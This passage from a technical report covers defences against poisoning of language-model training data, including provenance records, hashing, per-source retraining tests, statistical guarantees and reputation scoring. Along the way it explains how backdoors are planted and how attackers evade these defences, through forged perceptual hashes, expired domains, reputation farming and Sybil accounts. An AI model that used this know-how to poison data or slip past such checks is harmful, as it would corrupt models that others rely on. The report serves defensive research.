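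Only a signature from the named source, or trust in whoever collected the file, can show that the file came from that source. Stokes and colleagues expect it to be fairly easy to identify who signed a dataset, since there are far fewer datasets than photographs and videos. Ordinary web pages are harder to trace because almost none are signed. An encrypted connection lets the crawler verify that it has reached the right domain, but it leaves no proof that others can check, so later users of the crawl have to trust the crawler's operator. Even a correct domain name may mislead them, since the domain may have a new owner or a commenter may have written the text.

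A provenance record doesn't prove that the text is true. If one of the 14 comments recommends a worthless medicine, the hash will still match and the page will still have come from the newspaper's server. The NSA makes the same point about content credentials, which are signed records of origin attached to media files. They give context that helps people judge authenticity, but they don't show whether the content is true.

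A page could contain nothing false and still teach the model a backdoor by pairing a trigger with the attacker's chosen response. A provenance record can help indirectly with both false content and backdoors, because the developer can use it to identify whose conduct to examine.

### Hashes against split-view poisoning

A hash taken at curation defeats split-view poisoning, in which an attacker replaces the pictures at listed addresses after the list is compiled. The curator hashes each picture while compiling the list and publishes the hash beside the address. Anyone who downloads the picture later hashes it again and discards it if the hashes differ.

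Few people published or checked hashes before Carlini and colleagues drew attention to the problem. Of the datasets they studied, only two, both collections of faces, included hashes. For each of those datasets, only one of the six most popular download programs could check the hashes, and one of these two programs did so only if the user ran a separate script. After the researchers contacted them, the maintainers of six larger datasets published SHA-256 hashes. The researchers also added a checking option to the download program responsible for 75% of the requests they had logged.

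However, the check also rejects harmless changes. Websites routinely resize pictures, crop them or save them in a new format, and each of these changes the hash. In a dataset of 3.3 million images from 2018, Carlini and colleagues found that 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who insisted on a match would have discarded 62% of the pictures still available. The researchers found no malicious domain when they searched the same dataset for past attacks, so nearly all of the discarded pictures were probably harmless.

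Using a perceptual hash would keep more of these pictures, because it stays roughly the same when a picture is resized or slightly altered. But attackers can craft a poisoned picture to match the original's perceptual hash, so Carlini and colleagues don't consider it a meaningful defence. Their approach also assumes that the maintainer is honest and that the curator saw the picture before any attack. If an attacker already controlled the address by then, the poisoned picture would match the published hash.

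The figures for pictures are probably optimistic for web pages. A new comment, a changed date or a different menu changes a page's hash, even if the article is the same. Hashing only the extracted text would avoid some of these mismatches. The problem mostly disappears with Common Crawl's saved copies, because the hash only has to confirm that the copy arrived intact. However, Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody has a trusted original of the web to check the crawl against.

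### Comparing snapshots of the same page

Developers can also use the changes between crawls as evidence. Graf and colleagues propose comparing successive snapshots of a page and marking it as higher risk if new text from users has appeared. They have not tested the idea, but the steps are fairly simple:

1. Find pages whose addresses appear in both the old crawl and the new one.
2. Extract the text of both snapshots with the same version of the same tool. Otherwise, an upgrade to the tool could look like an edit to the page.
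3. Split each snapshot into paragraphs and hash them. Any hash that appears only in the new snapshot belongs to a new or altered paragraph.
4. Check whether that paragraph is in the article or the comment section, and flag it if users could have written it.

If the newspaper page had 30 paragraphs in January and has 33 in March, the developer might find that 30 hashes match and the other three belong to recent comments. The developer could then keep the article and either remove those three paragraphs or send them to a reviewer. Software should usually be able to find the comment section automatically. Graf and colleagues found the publishing software WordPress on 85.2% of pages with comments, so rules written for WordPress would cover most of them.

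A flag only shows that text is new. Honest readers post new comments every day, so most flags on a busy site would be false alarms. Carlini and colleagues note that there is no realistic limit on how much a web page may change between versions, so a large change isn't suspicious in itself. The method also has no earlier version to compare against when a crawler first visits a page. If an attacker posts a comment before that visit, later comparisons will treat it as old text.

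### How documents lose their origins

A developer that crawls the web itself can keep records from the start. But many developers download datasets that other people assembled from older ones, and the record of where the data came from tends to get lost in the process.

In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) audited 1,858 fine-tuning datasets from 44 widely used collections, tracing each one to its creators, sources and licence, partly by hand. They found that the original sources of the text were often lost or hard to find after several rounds of repackaging, so volunteers went through about 500 academic papers to recover them. Even so, "undisclosed web" remained one of the most common source entries, at 7.0% of the datasets. The auditors recorded each dataset's publication date, which gives only a latest possible date for its text and is too vague for comparing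 snapshots or linking a document to a known attack.

The audit found that GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, three dataset-sharing websites, listed no licence for between 69% and 72% of datasets. By searching for the creators' own statements, the auditors reduced the share with no known licence to about 30%. Some of the licences listed were wrong, and the auditors attribute many of these errors to contributors who copied the licence of the accompanying software instead of the data's.

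According to the audit, the licence information was too permissive for 29% of datasets on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code. These figures include missing labels as well as wrong ones. The audit's counts imply that about two-thirds of the GitHub cases were restricted datasets for which the site listed no licence.

A licence is one of the few origin fields that people have a legal reason to get right, so fields such as the author or time of collection are unlikely to be more complete or accurate. A missing licence doesn't suggest that anyone poisoned the data. Mahari and colleagues attribute such gaps to the effort of tracing so many sources and to copyright lawsuits, which give developers a reason not to disclose their sources.

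Ordinary processing can break the chain even inside one company. Deduplication, for example, keeps one copy of an article that appears on 40 websites and deletes the other 39. If the record drops the deleted copies' addresses, it no longer shows that the text was on 40 sites, which might have been the clearest sign of a coordinated campaign. Removing near-duplicates adds another risk, because the software may treat two versions of an article as copies when only one contains a planted comment. If it keeps the version with the comment but the record keeps the clean version's address, an investigator will look in the wrong place.

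Merging datasets causes similar trouble when the combined dataset gets a new name and its record lists only the datasets that went into it. Mahari and colleagues propose a structured summary for each dataset, called a Data Provenance Card, which software can combine with other cards when datasets merge. This preserves the list of sources, but an investigator still needs an identifier on each document to know which source it came from.

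Synthetic text, written by a language model, is the hardest case for provenance tracking. A rewritten article may share few sentences with the original, so neither its hash nor a text search leads back to the source. Claims planted in the original can still survive, as about two-thirds did when Graf and colleagues tested rewriting. If the developer recorded which original each rewritten version came from, it can delete all the versions once it discovers that the original was poisoned. Without that record, it may delete the original but still train on the rewritten versions.

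The record should also name the generating model, because a flaw in that model can affect all the text it generated. Some synthetic text has no parent document, for example when a developer asks a model to invent questions and answers. The chain then ends at the model, and tracing the text further requires searching the model's training data. Synthetic text is common in fine-tuning data. In the audit, 45.5% of the datasets with non-commercial or academic licences were synthetic, compared with 12.8% of those licensed for commercial use.

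### Standards for dataset records

Records are easier to share between organisations if everyone uses the same fields. The main standards were designed for different purposes, and none is a complete solution for web text.

The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, has developed a standard for describing datasets in general. IAPP's *Leading corporations proposed data provenance standards* reports that 19 companies, including IBM and Pfizer, backed the original proposal. Bobbit, in *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*, lists the standard's eight areas as source, lineage, legal rights, privacy, recency, type of data, intended use and restrictions. OASIS, a technical standards organisation, announced a committee in March 2025 to turn the Alliance's work into a formal standard (OASIS, 2025). A draft dated 7 May 2026 followed, and OASIS asked for comments by 12 June (*Invitation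 to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01*, 2026).

This standard covers many kinds of data, including text. OASIS describes labels for databases, tables and columns. For a web corpus stored as one large table, these labels could describe the collection and identify the column that holds addresses, but the developer would still have to fill in the address for every document. Bobbit's list of baseline fields includes an identifier, an issuer, dates and a licence, but no hash. A record with only those fields would describe a dataset but wouldn't show whether the file has changed.

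C2PA, an industry standard for content credentials, attaches a signed record to a file. OASIS describes C2PA's focus as the provenance of images. Even if a web page included a credential, software that extracts only the text would normally discard it, so a developer would have to verify the credential before extraction and copy the result into its own record.

A data bill of materials lists the components of an AI system, such as its datasets, software and earlier models. RAND's suggested tools for tracking provenance include one version, the CycloneDX Machine Learning Bill of Materials. OASIS contrasts its own work with a similar project at OpenSSF, an open-source security group, because that project deals mainly with the software supply chain. A bill of materials can help a developer find which of its models used a poisoned dataset. To trace the poison to a particular forum post, the developer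 needs a record for each document.

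## How can records of origin reveal poisoned data?

The most direct way to test whether data harms a model is to train the model with and without it and compare the results. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) uses this comparison in a defence called Reject on Negative Impact, which tests one email at a time. A developer who has recorded where each item came from can test everything from one source together, which takes fewer training runs and makes any harm easier to see.

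### Testing one email at a time

Nelson and colleagues designed the defence after attacking SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. In their dictionary attack, the attacker sends emails containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. The filter trains on these emails as spam, so it learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. When these emails made up 1% of the training messages, one version of the attack made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

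Reject on Negative Impact checks a new email before the filter trains on it:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from the existing pool.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new email.
3. Count how many more test messages the second filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat with fresh draws, five in all, and reject the email if the average harm is large.

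This works only when the training set is tiny. One email among 21 can change a filter a lot, but one among 10,000 would barely change it.

In a preliminary test, each dictionary-attack email reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8, out of roughly 25 in each test set. No ordinary spam email reduced it by more than 4.4 on average. A threshold between the two figures therefore caught every attack email without rejecting any of the 120 ordinary ones.

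The defence failed against a targeted attack like the one on a competitor's promotions described earlier. The attacker fills spam with words likely to appear in one future email, such as a rival's bid for a contract. The bid isn't among the test messages, so the filter's score on those messages hardly changes. With enough attack emails, guessing 30% of the words in each target email changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets.

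### Testing everything from one source together

In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017) apply the same comparison to groups of data that share an origin, such as a device, a user account or a device's software version. They assume that an attacker controls only some of the sources and can't forge the records of origin.

Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues' follow-up paper, *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments* (2018), gives an example of how poisoned data can cluster by origin. A regulator puts sensors around factories and trains a model to learn which emissions worsen the air. Each sensor signs its readings, so a factory can't fake where they came from. But its managers can release a harmful chemical beside the sensors around their factory on days when the air is clean, which teaches the model that the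 chemical is harmless. Because the managers can't reach other factories' sensors, all the misleading readings come from the same place.

If the developer has a trusted set, a small body of data verified by hand, the test works as follows:

1. Divide the untrusted data into groups by origin, for example one group per sensor.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted data and another on everything except one group.
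3. Test both models on the trusted set.
4. If the model trained without the group does better, remove the group permanently.
5. Repeat for each remaining group.

Suppose a compromised sensor contributes 100 misleading readings. Removing one of them changes little because the other 99 still have the same effect, while removing all 100 should visibly improve the model. Testing readings grouped by sensor also takes fewer comparisons. With ten sensors and 1,000 readings, the developer needs ten comparisons instead of 1,000.

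### Testing a source without a trusted set

Verifying data by hand may be too slow or expensive, so Baracaldo and colleagues give a second version of their method. It randomly puts half of each source's data into a training set and half into an evaluation set. For each source, the developer trains one model on the whole training set and another without that source's data. The developer then removes the source's data from the evaluation set and compares the two models on what remains. If the model trained without the source does better, the developer deletes the source's data from both sets.

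The researchers use a simple model to show why the suspect's data has to be removed from the evaluation set. The model predicts "yes" or "no" from a single number, x. For honest data, the answer is usually "yes" when x is above 0 and "no" when it is below, so the best boundary is 0. A dishonest source adds points labeled "no" at x = 10 and x = 1. Training on all the data moves the boundary to 2.84, so the model wrongly predicts "no" for many positive values of x.

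| Training data | Boundary | Accuracy with the suspect's points in the evaluation set | Accuracy with them removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2.84 | 82% | 82% |
| Everything except the suspect source | −0.20 | 78% | 93% |

Removing the poison brings the boundary close to 0, but accuracy appears to fall from 82% to 78% because the evaluation set contains the dishonest source's "no" points at x = 1. The poisoned model predicts "no" there and is marked correct, while the repaired model predicts "yes" and is marked wrong. Without those points, accuracy rises from 82% to 93% and the test identifies the source as harmful. The developer needs a record of origin to know which evaluation points to remove.

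### How well the group test works

Baracaldo and colleagues tested the version of their method that uses a trusted set on simulated devices, each contributing the same number of data points. Compromised devices sent only poisoned data, and the rest sent only clean data. This setup suits a method that accepts or rejects all of a device's data together. A forum account that posts honestly for months before adding a few poisoned comments would be harder to catch.

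In one experiment, two of the twelve devices were compromised, and their poisoned data lowered the model's accuracy by about 20%. The defence helped only when it had at least 120 trusted points. With 280, the model was nearly as accurate as one trained only on honest data. This is a lot of verified data for a training set of about 1,000 points, but the number needed may depend more on sampling noise than on the size of the training set. If a model is right 80% of the time, its measured accuracy on 120 points has a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points, compared with 2.4 on 280. Testing both models on the same points cancels some of this noise, but with a small trusted set the defence can still miss a moderately harmful source.

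Another experiment used handwritten digits, with about 120 training points. The defence reached nearly its full benefit with 150 trusted points, more than the training set contained. A developer with that much verified data could train on it instead, but the researchers did not include such a model in their comparison.

They also varied the share of compromised devices. The table gives the average accuracy when each device contributed 50 points. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

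| Compromised devices | No defence | Testing each item | Testing each device | Honest data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 62.1% | 65.9% | 72.8% | 93.0% |
| 30% | 50.2% | 50.6% | 73.0% | 92.6% |
| 40% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 73.8% | 92.7% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 92.5% |
| 60% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 72.8% | 92.4% |
| 70% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 91.4% |

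Testing each device helped a great deal when the attack was severe, but it lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 83.4% when only 10% of devices were compromised, probably because this defence removed honest devices. It deleted a group whenever the model did even slightly better without it, which can easily happen by chance.

The results for heavily compromised systems are less clear. The researchers write that, in an experiment with 100 points per device, neither defence improved accuracy once half the devices were compromised. But their table for smaller contributions shows gains at 50% and 60%, and some at 70%. The jump to 83.3% at 50% is also hard to explain, since the defence did worse with fewer compromised devices. It suggests that the averages are still quite noisy, even over 20 runs.

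In 2018, Baracaldo and colleagues added a threshold to protect honest sources. The developer first removes groups of known honest data and records how much the model's accuracy changes. The defence then flags a source only if removing it improves accuracy by more than the average change in those trials plus one standard deviation. If the changes follow a bell curve, an honest source will still exceed the threshold about 16% of the time, which amounts to one or two of every ten honest devices, or about 160 of every 1,000 honest websites. A stricter threshold would flag fewer honest sources but miss more dishonest ones.

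With the threshold, the defence needed 100 trusted points to help and 380 to come close to perfect detection. With 300 trusted points, it still improved accuracy when 70% of the devices were compromised. Without a trusted set, it helped only while less than 25% of the data was poisoned, because poison from other sources also gets into the evaluation set.

Attackers who control two sources can exploit this. In another simulation, device A's points shifted the boundary, while device B's points lay between the shifted boundary and the true one. Removing A moved the boundary back, so the model's predictions no longer matched the labels on B's points. Measured accuracy fell from 89% to 78%, which made A's data look legitimate. An attacker can also place B's points so that a legitimate device looks harmful.

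But the test still identified B as harmful in this simulation. The researchers therefore recommend rechecking every remaining source whenever the defence removes one, so that the test can detect A once B is gone. In the worst case, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of sources. Checking the sources closest to the shifted boundary first should reduce the work.

If there are many sources, removing any one of them may also make no measurable difference. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest training on only 10 to 20 randomly chosen sources, with and without the suspect source, and averaging the results of several trials. Each source has a larger effect on a smaller training set, which is also why Reject on Negative Impact uses 20 emails.

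### Why knowing the source makes a difference

The advantage of grouping data by source also has a mathematical basis. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) cites a classic result that if an attacker can alter a fixed share α of a single pool of training data, no learning method can guarantee an error rate below α/(1 − α). If α is 10%, the limit is about 11%, and collecting more data doesn't lower it.

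Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, show how learning changes when the learner knows which data came from the same source. In their example, a phone keyboard learns from millions of users which word people mean by a particular typo, and some users may coordinate to teach it an embarrassing correction.

Suppose honest users mean "the" half the time, each user supplies 100 examples, and 10% of users are attackers who always report "the". When all the examples are pooled, "the" makes up 55% of them, and the developer can't tell whether the true figure is 55% or whether it is 50% and some users are lying. If the developer groups the examples by user, the users who report "the" 100 times stand out, because most honest users report it between 40 and 60 times.

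Attackers can avoid standing out by reporting "the" only 60 times each, but they then raise the overall figure by one percentage point instead of five. If each user supplies 400 examples, honest users' shares vary half as much, so careful attackers can do only half the damage. Qiao and Valiant prove more generally that if a share ε of the sources is malicious and each source supplies k examples, the best achievable error is of order ε/√k. Their guarantee covers only malicious shares below 1 in 900, so the 10% example illustrates the idea but falls outside the theorem.

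They also prove that if honest sources' data can differ from the true pattern by an amount η, no method can reliably reduce the error below 2η + ε/√(2k). More examples shrink only the second term. This is a serious limit for web text, because a hospital's website and a football forum differ far more than two phone users' typing mistakes do, so attackers have much more room to look like an unusual but honest source.

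Qiao and Valiant's main method would be too slow for a large vocabulary because its running time grows exponentially with the number of possible words. Chen, Li and Moitra (2019) looked for faster methods in *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches*. According to *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020), the number of sources one later method needs grows only roughly in proportion to the number of possible words.

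Konstantinov and colleagues extend the idea from word frequencies to machine learning in general. Their method measures how different two sources are by looking for a model that does well on one and badly on the other. It keeps any source that is close enough to at least half of the others. If fewer than half the sources are corrupt, any source that passes must be close to at least one honest source, so training on it can't do much harm. With enough data from each source, the error approaches the best possible level.

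They also prove that merging the data first removes this guarantee. When 10% of sources are corrupt, on some tasks that a perfect model could solve, any method that ignores the source labels has at least a 5% chance of an error rate above 1.4%. Collecting more data does not lower that 1.4% figure.

The guarantee has two conditions that web data may not meet. The first is that all honest sources provide the same kind of data, so a filter based on the guarantee could reject an honest site for being unusual. The second is that each source provides a substantial amount of data, and adding more sources doesn't make up for having too little from each. If an attacker posts every comment from a new account and the developer treats each account as a source, grouping by source reveals almost nothing. The attacker may also create enough accounts to outnumber the honest ones. Grouping by website, network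 address or posting time might then work better, if the developer recorded those details.

When at least half the sources are corrupt, comparing them with each other can't show which side is honest. A trusted set can. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, give each source a weight instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. They choose the weights that make this total as small as possible:

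Σ wᵢdᵢ + λ√(Σ wᵢ²/mᵢ)

Here, wᵢ is the weight of source i, dᵢ is its difference from the trusted set, and mᵢ is the number of examples it supplied. The weights add up to 1. The first part favours sources that resemble the trusted set, while the second favours using many examples from many sources. The researchers balance the two with λ, which they choose by testing on the trusted data.

They tried the method on animal pictures, with 500 trusted images and 59 other sources of 500 images each. Even with 55 of the 59 sources corrupted, it did significantly better than training on the trusted images alone in 325 of 510 comparisons and never significantly worse. The gains were smaller on Amazon reviews of 957 products, where the other sources were uncorrupted but often irrelevant. The error rate was 28.9%, compared with 30.1% for the trusted reviews alone and 31.2% for all the reviews merged.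 The corruptions in the picture experiment were crude, such as blurring images or shuffling labels, and a backdoor designed to look like normal data would be a harder test.

### Applying the comparison to language models

Testing each source by retraining is impractical for pretraining, because a million websites would require about a million extra training runs. It is more practical for fine-tuning, where a developer might buy examples from 20 suppliers and would need only 20 short runs.

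Even then, comparing ordinary accuracy may miss the poison. The backdoored agents described earlier kept their benchmark scores, and Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) note in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* that many attacks don't change a model's validation performance.

Some backdoors have visible side effects. *ToxScreen* (2026) examined roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Some scored far from normal on tests of truthfulness, and backdoored models also became easier to manipulate into breaking their safety rules. A developer should therefore test for these effects as well as general accuracy, but a normal result doesn't rule out a backdoor.

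The group test works with any measure of performance, so developers can choose one that matches the suspected attack. To look for bias towards a company, they could compare how often models trained with and without each supplier's file prefer that company. This might expose a file like the one Draganov and colleagues made, since direct questioning revealed the open bias in their finished models. As with any test of a finished model, developers still have to guess the right subject or trigger.

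Small proxy models could reduce the compute needed for the comparisons. Training compute grows roughly with the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens. By that measure, the smallest standard run in Souly and colleagues' experiment used about 1/470 as much compute as the largest. The same 250 documents produced a gibberish backdoor in both models, so the small one would have been a good proxy for that attack. A small model could be a poor proxy for an attack that makes an agent write harmful commands, because that backdoor worked much better in larger models.

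A proxy trained on a random tenth of a training set containing 250 poisoned documents would get about 25 of them. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, even 100 were too few, so the proxy could look clean when the full model would not. A developer with records of origin can select whole sources instead. If one source supplied all 250 documents, selecting it would put all of them in the proxy's training data.

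*SCOUT* (2025) uses a temporary model in a different way, to clean data for fine-tuning text classifiers. The developer trains the temporary model on part of the data and measures how strongly each word pushes the model towards a particular answer. Words with an unusually strong and consistent effect may be triggers, so the developer removes the suspicious examples, discards the temporary model and trains the real one. The check makes a single fine-tuning run take about 19% to 32% longer. It doesn't need records of origin, but they would show whether the suspicious examples came from the same supplier. The method depends on individual words having a detectable effect, so it may not help against a slant spread across otherwise ordinary text.

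Testing suspicious data in isolation can also miss poisoning. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found poisoned examples that failed to plant a backdoor on their own but did so reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples show the model that the normal behaviour applies without the trigger, so it learns to connect the bad behaviour with the trigger. A developer who fine-tunes a proxy model on one supplier's file alone could therefore approve a file that becomes dangerous in the full mixture. Testing each source together with trusted examples of the same kind is safer.

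A record of origin also allows a comparison that doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. Esfandiari and colleagues propose a statistical test for whether a source has become poisoned, which compares its new data with its earlier, clean data. They prove that an effective attack must leave a statistical difference between the two, which the test can detect more often than guessing would. This guarantee is weak, but the test did considerably better in experiments on images. Web text could be harder to test, because honest websites also change their subjects and style.

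### Tracing a bad output back to its source

Sometimes a developer discovers poisoning only after training, when the model produces a suspicious answer, and then needs to find the data that caused it. The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) distinguishes between methods that identify this data from a finished model and methods that developers build in before training.

Influence functions are a way to do it afterwards. They estimate how an output would change if the developer added or removed a training document, without retraining the model. The usual formula is:

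influence of a document ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ)

θ stands for the model's weights. ∇L describes how the training error on the document changes with each weight, and ∇f does the same for the output being investigated. H describes how sharply the total training error curves around the current weights. If f measures how likely the model is to give the suspicious answer, a large positive result means training on the document probably made that answer more likely.

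*IF-GUIDE* (2025) uses these estimates to find training text that contributes to toxic output and reduce its effect during training. A developer could also add up the estimates for all documents from the same source. The total might show that one website has a large effect, even if no single document stood out.

The sum is still only an approximation because it treats the documents' effects as separate. Clarke and colleagues showed that poisoned and clean examples can together produce a behaviour that the poisoned ones alone do not. The developer also needs a suspicious output to start from, so they can't use this method to search for a backdoor whose trigger nobody has found.

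*DebugLM* (2026) trains a model to associate its answers with the sources of its training data. Each fine-tuning example appears in two forms, one normal and one with a special debugging signal before the question and a source tag after the answer. The developer can later add the signal to a question and read which source the model associates with its answer. This works much like a backdoor that the developer plants on purpose.

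The tag identifies only a dataset, and it could be wrong because the model predicts it rather than retrieving a stored fact. For a fine-tuning set with a few dozen suppliers, the developer could still use the tag to decide where to look first.

Searching the training data for a poisoned model's strange response might not lead to the altered documents. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) trained language models to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training data. They altered less than 0.005% of the tokens, with no loss of performance on benchmarks. They wanted to help dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data, but an attacker could use the same method. Influence estimates may find the altered documents more reliably than a text search, since they compare documents by their effects on the model's weights rather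 than by their wording.

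## How can a source's reputation be judged, and how does that judgement fail?

A source's reputation is an estimate of how far a developer can trust its next document. Developers can base it on a hand-made list, on which sites link to the source, on how often its statements match known facts, or on how its earlier documents turned out. All of these take far less work than training a model with and without the source, so a developer can apply them to millions of websites. But the evidence always comes from earlier documents or other people's sites, and the next document may be different.

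### Lists and links

An allowlist names the sources a developer will accept, and a blocklist names those it will reject. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang include source allowlists among the defences against hostile web pages, emails and other outside documents, but their survey gives no measurements of how well allowlists work. A blocklist stops only sources that somebody has already identified, so an attacker can get around it by registering a new domain, which costs a few dollars a year. An allowlist stops the new domain, but it also excludes every legitimate site that nobody has checked.

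Search engines had to judge reputation long before language model developers did, and they used links as evidence. PageRank, Google's original ranking method, gives a page a high score if many high-scoring pages link to it. Common Crawl ranks domains partly by harmonic centrality, which adds up 1/d for every other domain, where d is the fewest links needed to get from that domain to the one being scored. A domain with direct links from 10 domains, and with 100 more domains two steps away, scores 10 + 50 = 60. These ranks influence which sites Common Crawl's crawler visits, so they affect training data before a developer applies any filter.

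An attacker can raise either score by building many sites that link to one another. TrustRank, a method proposed in 2004 to fight search spam, makes this harder. People first check a small set of good sites by hand. Trust then passes from these sites along links and shrinks at each step. If a checked site with a trust of 1 links to four others and passes on 85% of its trust, each receives about 0.21. A cluster of fake sites receives no trust until a trusted site links to one of them, but one careless link, or one planted in a comment, may be enough.

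Some propagandists appear to plan for link-based ranking. Главком's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, citing Bloomberg, describes 73 leaked documents about the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under US, British and EU sanctions. The agency planned reference sites that looked like Wikipedia and about 200,000 web pages for Germany, with monthly edits meant to influence search results and "train" six AI platforms. An expert quoted in the article says the approach floods the web with content that links back to the agency's material. Bloomberg found three of the imitation encyclopedias, which their hosting company later blocked, so the documents are better evidence of the agency's intentions than of its success.

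### Agreement with known facts

Links mostly measure popularity. In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) tried to measure accuracy instead. They defined a site's trustworthiness as the probability that a fact it states is correct. They worked at Google, where software had extracted 2.8 billion simple facts from more than two billion web pages. Each fact had three parts, such as a person, the word "nationality" and a country.

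Nobody could check billions of facts by hand, so the method estimates the facts and the sites together:

1. Give every site the same starting accuracy, such as 0.8.
2. For each question, such as a person's nationality, work out how likely each answer is, giving more weight to accurate sites.
3. Set each site's accuracy to the average probability of the facts it states.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

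The starting values can also come from an existing database of facts, which improved the results considerably.

The extraction software made far more mistakes than the websites did, and a simple version of the method would have counted those mistakes against the websites. In one of the researchers' examples, four pages give a person's correct nationality, two give a wrong one and two give none. Five extraction programs of varying quality read the pages and between them report each nationality 12 times, so a simple count ends in a tie. The full method also estimates how reliable each program is, so it can attribute many of the wrong reports to the two worst programs.

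The scores differed greatly from PageRank. The researchers checked 100 random sites that scored above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy, but only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy.

The method has a serious weakness against organised deception, because it assumes that sites make their mistakes independently. In the second step, a site with accuracy A multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by

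nA / (1 − A)

where n is the number of possible wrong answers. With ten wrong answers, a site with an accuracy of 0.95 multiplies the odds by 190, and a mediocre site with an accuracy of 0.6 multiplies them by 15. Three mediocre sites that agree multiply them by 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 and easily outvote the excellent one. This is reasonable if the three reached the answer separately, but it is a mistake if one person runs all three. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that some sites copy from others and that detecting copies among billions of sources remained unsolved.

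An attacker could also fill a site with true but trivial facts. In the sample of 100 sites, 12 failed the check because too many of their facts were trivial, such as a Hindi film site stating that each film was in Hindi. Many documents contain no facts the software can check, and the researchers could score only 5.6 million of 26 million websites. A page that plants a backdoor also may not state anything false.

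### Past conduct

A developer that has received documents from a source before can use its own records. A common formula is:

score = (accepted + 1) / (accepted + rejected + 2)

The added 1 and 2 act like one imaginary acceptance and one imaginary rejection, so a new source starts at 0.50 instead of at an extreme. A source with 98 acceptances and no rejections scores 99/100, or 0.99. If the developer then detects ten bad documents in a row, the score falls only to 99/110, or 0.90. The developer would have to detect 99 bad documents in a row before the source scored lower than a new one.

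The formula reacts slowly because it gives a document from three years ago the same weight as one from this morning. That suits a source whose quality never changes, but an account can change hands overnight, so recent documents have to count for more. One way to do this is to reduce the weight of all earlier documents by 10% each time a new one arrives.

| The source's record so far | All documents count equally | Recent documents count more |
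|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 98 accepted | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Then 1 rejected | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Then 4 more rejected | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Then 5 more rejected | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Then 34 accepted | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The last row shows that when old acceptances lose weight, old rejections do too. After ten bad documents, an attacker needs only 34 harmless ones to get back to 0.90. The developer can prevent this by letting acceptances fade but keeping rejections at full weight. The source in the table could then never rise above 0.50, however well it behaved. That may be too harsh for a newspaper whose website was hacked for a day, so a person should be able to clear the record once the owner has fixed the problem.

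Both versions count only the bad documents the developer detects. A poisoned document that gets through counts as an acceptance and improves the attacker's score. The text filters that Draganov and colleagues tested caught less than 6% of their poisoned examples. If a source with 98 acceptances sent 250 poisoned documents and the developer caught 15 of them, the source would still score 0.95 under the simple formula. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a source is trustworthy if the developer has no reliable way to recognise the attack.

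### Ways to get a good name

An attacker can buy or steal a source that already has a good reputation, earn a good reputation, or spread the attack across so many sources that none of them needs one.

An attacker may be able to buy a good reputation just by buying an expired domain. Carlini and colleagues showed how cheaply someone could take over old addresses listed in image datasets. A text site's links and past record also stay attached to its domain, so a buyer would acquire them too. A developer can reduce this risk by returning a source's reputation score to 0.50 whenever its domain registration lapses or the registered owner changes. This won't catch every sale, because a buyer can take over the company that owns the domain and leave the registration unchanged. A sudden change of subject or writing style might then be the only sign.

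A hijacked account is harder to spot because the provenance record correctly names the account a document came from, even though someone else posted it. The rightful owner will often notice and complain, so a waiting period between collection and training is useful. A reputation score that gives more weight to recent conduct helps only after the developer has detected the first few bad documents.

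When the required reputation score is low, an attacker can reach it with a little good behaviour. Under the simple formula, a new account reaches 0.90 after eight accepted documents, so an attacker could have a language model write eight harmless or even useful posts, then send the poison. Raising the requirement to 0.99 means 98 accepted posts, which an automated program can easily write, but it would exclude most honest people who comment occasionally. Requiring the account to be a year old may work better, since software can't shorten the wait, though an attacker can buy old accounts or prepare them in advance.

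An attacker can defeat a score based on repeated conduct by using many false identities, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Suppose an attacker opens 250 accounts and posts eight harmless documents from each, then one poisoned document from each. The attack takes 2,000 harmless documents, and no account has a second offence. If the developer catches one account, its score drops to 0.82, but the other 249 scores don't change. The attacker can also abandon an account with a bad record and start again at 0.50, so a newcomer's score should never be high enough to bring full trust. The developer can also make accounts harder to open, for example by requiring a verified identity, or score accounts in groups, as suggested earlier for the retraining tests. A limit on the total contribution from all new accounts also helps, because opening more accounts doesn't raise it.

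### Untrusted comments on a trusted page

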